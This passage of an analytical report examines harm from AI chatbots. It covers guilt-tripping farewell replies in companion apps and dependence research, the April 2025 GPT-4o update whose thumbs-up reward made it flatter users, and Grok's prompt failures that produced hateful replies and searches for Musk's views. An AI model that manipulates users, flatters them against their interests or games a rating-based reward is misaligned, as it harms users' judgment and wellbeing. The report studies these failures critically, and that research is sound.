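The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but only the companions' messages in these conversations were real.

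De Freitas and colleagues see Flourish as evidence that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. But it may also use a different model and different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those aims. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well either, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the other five. On Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users may have written some of them to be possessive.

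In the next experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. To isolate the effect of the reply, the app answered with one of six prepared lines, chosen at random. People who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. People who received one of the other four lines stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

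Only that line differed between the groups, so a deployer can prolong conversations by changing a single reply. People stayed because the "one more thing" line made them curious or because the pushier lines made some of them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 conversations in which people wrote again, about three-quarters included another statement that they were leaving.

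Spending an extra minute and a half with an unfamiliar chatbot is far from dependence. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so they may not be good for business, though a company that measures only session length wouldn't notice this.

### Do companions make people lonelier?

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT looked for longer-term effects in a four-week randomised trial with 981 people (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They varied how the chatbot communicated (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

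What people wrote and how the chatbot responded differed between the assigned conditions, but none of the conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had.

The trial can't show whether heavy use made participants worse off, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because everyone had one. It didn't vary the chatbots' memory or unprompted messages. Use was also fairly light, at just over 300,000 messages in total, or about 11 per person per day, which is very little compared with two hours a day on Character.AI.

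A newer trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people without a companion. Researchers assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against treating frequent use as a sign of addiction.

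*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for longer but without random assignment. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people seemed to account for it. Surveying the same people twice makes it easier to see which change came first, but nearly two-thirds dropped out. The researchers corrected for the dropout statistically, though no correction can rule out that a bad year led some people both to see less of their friends and to rely on a companion chatbot.

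Other studies find benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how models respond to users who become dependent on them, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. A chatbot may also both help and harm the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues on "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more problematic habits, so a trial that measured only loneliness would count them as a success.

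### When a company changes the companion

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and users described something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites another study in which Replika users reported intense loss when a change of policy or technology suddenly altered or ended the relationship. *CoMPASS* mentions similar grief in an online community for people with AI partners after companies changed model versions.

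Much of this evidence comes from people who chose to talk about their distress, so it may underrepresent users who were less affected. Still, the studies agree that users can become attached to a particular character and that a deployer can remove it overnight. A restriction meant to protect users may therefore hurt the ones who depend on the companion most.

Character.AI's bankruptcy could test this on a much larger scale. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company filed in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In December it agreed to sell the app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, subject to a judge's approval. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

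Adults' chat histories are part of the sale. States objecting to the sale say that some of those chats concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and that the contract doesn't require the buyer to follow the old privacy policies or honour data deletion requests. The buyer would also get the models, so users could be talking to the same model under an owner with different plans for it.

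### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and had withdrawn from his family. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), she also alleged that the company neither offered help nor notified her when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Google has said that it is separate from Character.AI and had no part in designing or managing that company's models.

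In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. A missing age check could be such a defect, but the content of a single reply might not. This distinction is close to the one between context and model.

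In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* adds that the companies didn't disclose the terms. No jury heard the case, so no court has decided whether the app's design caused Setzer's death.

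The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information about suicide. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had been at risk before he started using it, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

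OpenAI has faced many more suits since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October 2026, many of those filed in California's state courts had been joined in a single proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so if the allegations are true, a product doesn't need a romantic persona to cause this kind of harm.

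### What companies and regulators changed

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The guidelines defined which replies staff should accept when building and training the chatbots, so a model could learn behavior that the company's rules allowed. Deleting the rule stops staff from approving more such replies, but a model that has already learned to give them may need retraining.

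Character.AI mainly changed who could use its product. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and offer them tools for making videos and stories instead. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* reports that the company limited teenagers to two hours a day in the meantime and planned to lower the limit gradually. The gradual reduction was sensible, given how Replika's users had reacted to a sudden change. The company also promised new age checks, using its own software and outside services. Without them, a 14-year-old could get round the ban by claiming to be 20.

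The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect minors. The order did not require them to change their products, but it could give the regulator facts about the products' design that outside researchers have to guess at.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates more of the chatbot's design. Companion chatbot operators must make clear that users are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind any user they know to be a minor to take a break. The law leaves companies to decide how memory works, what to charge and, in most cases, how the chatbot replies when a user says goodbye.

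### 1,331 incidents involving children

Lawsuits cover the most serious cases, so they give little idea of what usually goes wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. Most came from the OECD's monitor of news reports. Two people coded each incident by the type of harm and the failure most directly involved.

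| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The first row includes 146 incidents, or 11% of the total, in which the main problem was overreliance or a misleadingly humanlike design. Setzer's death is one of them. The rest of the collection is very mixed, and includes cases of pupils making fake nude images of classmates and a school security system mistaking a bag of chips for a gun.

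These figures don't measure how often companions harm children, because they count news reports, court cases and similar records. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that gradual dependence is rarely reported in the news. They also call their findings on causes provisional, because the coders agreed only moderately about which failure was primary (a score of 0.67, where 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions).

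The table is also hard to use as evidence that context was to blame, because Jiao and colleagues count every incident they attribute to humanlike design as a deployment failure, even if the chatbot's warmth came from the model's training. Their discussion of Setzer's case is more useful than the totals. They point out that months of conversation can end in harm without any single reply breaking a safety rule, so a company that checks one reply at a time can miss the problem.

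### Incentives, long conversations and vulnerable users

People disagree about whether to blame companies that profit from attachment, models that behave badly in long conversations, or problems that users already had.

The evidence that incentives shaped these chatbots is strongest for how long people stay in a conversation. All five apps with manipulative replies sold premium extras, and the experiment with Jessie shows that such replies keep people chatting longer. But nobody outside the companies knows whether staff wrote the replies, rewarded them in training or simply failed to remove them. The evidence that longer sessions cause serious harm is also weak, because the four-week trial found worse outcomes only among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

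OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Williams and colleagues found that training on users' ratings can also make replies worse. But long conversations are riskier even if the model stays equally reliable throughout. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, someone who receives ten replies has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, while someone who receives 2,000 has about an 86% chance.

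A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing the rate of harmful replies at message 10 with the rate at message 1,000. A rising rate would mean that something goes wrong in the model as the conversation grows, while a constant rate would mean that the danger comes from the amount of use, which the product's design affects. The researcher could also run one long script through several models in the same app, and then through one model in several apps. *CoMPASS* is a step towards the comparison across models, because it tests them over many turns with simulated users who become increasingly dependent.

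Users' prior difficulties matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a study of people using a companion built on GPT-3, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users discussed suicide with it. Among so many people in distress, some would die by suicide even if every reply were perfect, so a death after long use doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

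Plaintiffs sometimes describe the user's vulnerability themselves. The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In a complaint quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, they also say he was "more than ready to believe" the delusions. The chatbot may still be a cause, because a harm can require both a susceptible person and an exposure. A company that sells companionship should expect many of its customers to be lonely.

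The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned how much people used a chatbot, or whether its memory and unprompted messages were switched on. If users' vulnerability explained all the harm, the groups would fare equally well. Until somebody runs such a trial, the evidence that design keeps people talking is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them ill. Companies don't have to wait for the answer to protect children, because age checks and a route to human help cost far less than a new model and would be useful under any of these explanations.

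### Which checks were available

Dependence belongs in the human-interaction layer of Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 scheme, which was published before Setzer's and Raine's deaths but after Replika's change. The ripple effect trap dates from 2019, so Replika's team could have used it. A team that took it seriously would have asked what users relied on before removing it.

The human-interaction layer meets both criteria for manipulative goodbyes. A team checking how its app treats people could have held a few short conversations, said goodbye and read the replies. This would have exposed the problem in five of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and found no problem in the sixth, Flourish.

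The layer does less well on severe harm. The natural check is to follow users for several weeks. OpenAI and MIT did this, and their randomised comparison gave no reason to change the product. Their trial had 981 participants, which is also too few to catch rare events. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm, a trial of that size has less than a one in ten chance of including even one such case.

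Testers could instead write to the app for several weeks as a distressed 14-year-old, and record whether it ever checks their age, interrupts the conversation or directs them to help. The 2018 heading of assurance emphasizes monitoring, which suggests a similar test. If Garcia's allegations are right, such a test would have caught the app's lack of response to suicidal thoughts. It would have revealed much less about how many ordinary users were becoming dependent on the app.

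## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, April 2025

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a companion chatbot's manipulative reply came from its training or its instructions. A failed ChatGPT update in April 2025 is easier to examine, because OpenAI published an account of how it trained, tested and launched the update. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

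### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained straight away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

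Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as more balanced and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The version that OpenAI restored also had problems. Staff called the April update HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. After users complained about HH, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included GG. OpenAI went back to GG rather than an earlier version because GG was better at maths, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which lasted for weeks or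 months. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain most of those conversations.

### Adding ratings to the reward

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it to imitate good replies. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each counts.

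The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, a user shares a weak business plan and the model could reply in two ways. An honest reply that points out the flaws scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on ratings. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $P$ is the primary score, $U$ is the rating score and $w$ is the weight given to ratings, the total reward is

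$$R = P + wU$$

| Weight on ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Above a weight of 0.5 the flattering reply wins, although the primary signal still favours honesty and nobody has asked for flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a difference in reward changes a model's behaviour. In their idealised version of training, the odds of a flattering reply rather than an honest one are multiplied by

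$$e^{\beta(R_{\text{flattering}}-R_{\text{honest}})}$$

where $\beta$ is how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the model flatters 10% of the time before this training, and $\beta$ is 10. If ratings have no weight, training reduces flattery to about 1.5%. If they have a weight of 1, training increases it to about 45%. The effect is much smaller when the model is already nearly certain to be honest. Starting from 0.1%, flattery would rise only to about 0.7%.

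OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes the changes in the update weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". But it didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, so outsiders can't calculate how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also blamed the combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using memory and more recent data. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

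Other accounts put more of the blame on user ratings. Staff told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's two posts leave it unclear whether training on ratings was new. The first describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of shaping the model, while the second calls them an additional signal in this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company appeared to be training on the ratings for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

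### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI first tested the update on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Neither category included flattery of ordinary users, such as praise for a terrible business plan. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

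OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing it with the existing version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how people used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return each day. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it should have earned more of them whether it was useful or flattering. The A/B test therefore couldn't reveal the problem with the reward.

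OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the formal test results, but they differ on how clear a warning managers had.

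OpenAI launched the update because the A/B testers had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they could offer only an impression against figures for ratings and daily use. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the figures looked good.

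### What researchers already knew

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also tended to back down when a user questioned a correct answer. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

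Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared, to find out whether people's preferences encouraged sycophancy. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred, although raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. The researchers then examined a preference model, a network trained to predict such choices, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

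These findings gave reason to expect the April failure, but not to be certain of it. Some kinds of sycophancy fell when Sharma and colleagues had the preference model pick the best of several replies, while others rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Williams and colleagues came closer to what OpenAI did, because they trained a model directly on thumbs-up ratings, though the ratings came from simulated users. In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after this training, so a company that ran them could have missed the problem.

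Newer evidence suggests that how strongly ratings favor agreement depends on their source. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, compared three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

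Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't generally teach models to flatter. But their third dataset, Chatbot Arena, looks more like OpenAI's situation, because it consists of votes by real users on an open website. When those users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 points among the annotators in five countries. People who want support in an argument with a friend may be poor judges of whether they deserve it, and they also rate ChatGPT's responses with the thumbs-up button.

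### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions and plans 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one of the questions, from someone who had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

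Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. After eight exchanges, the people who had used it rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

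The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. In those experiments, neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed people's judgments. People also rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would therefore tend to favour a model that worsened its users' judgment.

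These experiments measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange, so we don't know how many would have apologised a week later. Reddit voters can also be wrong about who should apologise. Sycophancy can do damage even when the right answer isn't in dispute. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a chatbot that always echoed novices' beliefs with one that corrected their mistakes, and concluded that sycophantic models mislead novices who are trying to solve problems.

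### Newer models and the end of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Sycophancy remains a problem in newer models, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message increased such agreement by about 7 percentage points, while a long, impersonal text slightly reduced it. Each comparison used the same model, so the increase came from the deployment context. This fits OpenAI's suspicion about memory, but doesn't show how sycophantic each model was to begin with.

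Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with judges that played those qualities down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result may not be typical.

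Sycophancy may also have more than one mechanism inside a model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the effect of a user's stated opinion to a small number of attention heads, which move information between parts of a text. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But different heads were involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?" A company that fixes one kind of sycophancy should therefore test for the other separately.

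Some users wanted GPT-4o back, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes complaints that GPT-5 had lost the rapport and private language they had built with the older model. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October he promised a version of ChatGPT with a similar personality. That month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

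OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because newer models offered more choice of personality and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported the previous autumn. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could keep using it after that.

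### A bad reward and a bad launch

The rollback changed the model, and the system prompt edit changed its context. OpenAI says the edit mitigated much of the harm, so a better context could evidently hide some of the effects of training. But the difference between HH and GG came from training. OpenAI had changed the reward to favour behaviour that its own written rules discouraged, which is a textbook error of objective, or failure of outer alignment. The framework by Ezell and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion, since it counts reward functions among system factors.

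Even if the flattery came from users' preferences, OpenAI was still in error, because it chose to use approval as a measure of a good reply and decided how much it should count. Shapira and colleagues usefully distinguish between rewards that check a fact, such as whether a program passes its tests, and rewards learned from people's choices. If the first kind favours bad answers, somebody has specified it badly, but if the second kind favours agreement, it may be an accurate record of what raters like. An accurate measure can still be the wrong one to use, as it was with Impact Pro, which predicted medical costs accurately but whose developer wrongly used cost as a measure of need.

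OpenAI also says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't made a primary focus. How people use a model does affect how much harm flattery can do, since praising someone's delusions can put them in hospital, while praising a bad poem may only waste their time. But OpenAI had reason to expect such use. In 2020 its staff had debated whether Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, was encouraging emotional dependence. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

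The reward explains why the update flattered people, but not why OpenAI released it after its own experts had doubts. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and the update did well on it. Another manager judged by the same measure might also have launched it, so the release had a structural cause. OpenAI was able to resist this pressure, since it withdrew the update within days. But it did so only after public embarrassment, and the version it restored was also too sycophantic.

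### Whether outer alignment would have caught it

Several decompositions already covered the faulty reward. It fits under scalable oversight in the 2016 list of accident problems, because a thumbs-up is an easily collected substitute for a careful judgment. It also fits under specification in the 2018 division and outer alignment in the 2019 one.

Outer alignment leads to the most direct check. Before adding a reward signal, a team can look for replies that would score well on it but that the company doesn't want. For thumbs-up ratings, it could write 200 messages in which users state a false belief or a bad plan, collect replies from the old and new versions, and ask independent judges which replies correct the user. A model that praised only good plans would pass. A team could have run this test without foreseeing the scandal, because Sharma and colleagues had published their test questions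 in 2023 and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The check would probably have caught HH, because expert testers noticed its flattery before launch and ordinary users noticed it almost immediately. Results from Williams and colleagues suggest that it could miss a model that manipulates people more subtly. Comparing HH only with GG would also have made GG look acceptable, so the team would have needed a baseline of human replies, like the one Cheng and colleagues used.

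Outer alignment therefore meets both criteria for the reward. The human-interaction layer of the 2023 evaluation scheme meets them less well, because a team could reasonably have thought that the A/B test covered it. Neither would have guaranteed that managers acted on a bad result. A measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that the model was "off", but OpenAI's launch process in April 2025 still allowed managers to release the model.

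## Grok's instructions and settings, 2025

OpenAI's first fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o was a new system prompt. Editing a system prompt can also cause a failure, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. xAI also owns the social network X, where people can ask Grok a question by typing "@grok" in a post, and Grok replies in public. xAI was therefore both developer and deployer when Grok's answers went wrong in May and July 2025.

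### How a few lines reach every answer

A model receives one long text and continues it a piece of a word at a time. When someone asks Grok a question on X, software assembles that text from several sources.

| Part of the text | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company | When somebody edits it |
| Posts in the thread and any search results | Other users and websites | With each question |
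| The question | The person asking | With each question |

Suppose a user finds an angry thread about late trains and asks a chatbot when the last train leaves. With a plain system prompt, the chatbot gives the time. If the company adds a line telling it to match the tone of the thread, the same model may also insult the rail company. That line is part of the input for every answer, so it could do far more damage in a thread full of abuse about an ethnic group.

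### South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. When asked why business software is hard to replace, it might also mention claims of a "white genocide" there, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed those claims.

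xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got round the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording. Grok told users what its instructions had been, but *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* warns that chatbots can make such things up.

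xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that incident on an employee's unapproved edit.

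### Sixteen hours in July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and endorsed violence against Jews. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed, says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI had promised checks in May, and the signatories asked which of them it had put in place.

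xAI published an explanation that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input had added a set of old instructions that were supposed to be out of use. The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI's staff then ran ablations, tests in which they remove parts of the input to see which ones matter, and blamed three instructions:

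- Grok should not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post.
- It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement, in which the company claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI deleted the old instructions and the code that had added them. It then tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong and added new checks before release.

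Other accounts attributed the failure to a different line. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's published prompt over the previous weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line on 8 July. Willison found that the line xAI blamed, about offending people, had never appeared in the published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's explanation about old code, but it also means that anyone who relied on the published prompts would have missed that line.

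The two explanations imply different starting times for the hateful replies, over the weekend if the published line was enough and after 11 pm on Monday if the old instructions were necessary. Anyone with a complete archive of Grok's replies could check this. Some evidence supports xAI's version, because by 15 July xAI had restored a similar "politically incorrect" line, apparently without the same result. But the comparison is weak because xAI had also introduced a new model, Grok 4, by then.

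### Looking up the owner's opinion

When Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) explains that the system prompt didn't tell it to do this. On controversial topics, the prompt told it to find sources representing all sides. In a report carried by SpaceDaily, the news agency AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts for some of the other questions it tried, but not for most.

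Willison quotes xAI's explanation. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis".

xAI used another prompt edit for a related problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler", a name Grok had called itself on 8 July. The earlier failure had become part of the text that the new model retrieved. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

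xAI changed Grok's instructions in both July episodes, but while old instructions had produced the hateful replies, Grok consulted Musk because of the model's inference about whom to agree with. xAI seems to have accepted this, since it also said that a fix to the underlying model was coming. An investigator therefore can't conclude that a prompt caused a failure just because a new prompt stopped it.

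### Would another model have behaved better?

xAI's claim that the July failure was independent of the model could mean that the change which set it off was outside the model. This is well supported. xAI's ablations kept the model and varied the instructions, and the company said that no other service using its models was affected. But those services may not have given the model hostile threads to imitate, and xAI published no figures from its ablations.

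Reporters at the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts that the company had used at different times. Without these prompts, Grok gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The prompts affected Grok's answers but didn't give xAI full control over them.

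The claim could also mean that any model would have responded to the old instructions the same way. xAI has given no evidence for this. Outsiders can copy the instructions into another model, but they can't rerun the full configuration without the old code and the exact text that Grok received. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and compliance depends partly on training. xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so outsiders know little about how the company trains its models to handle such requests.

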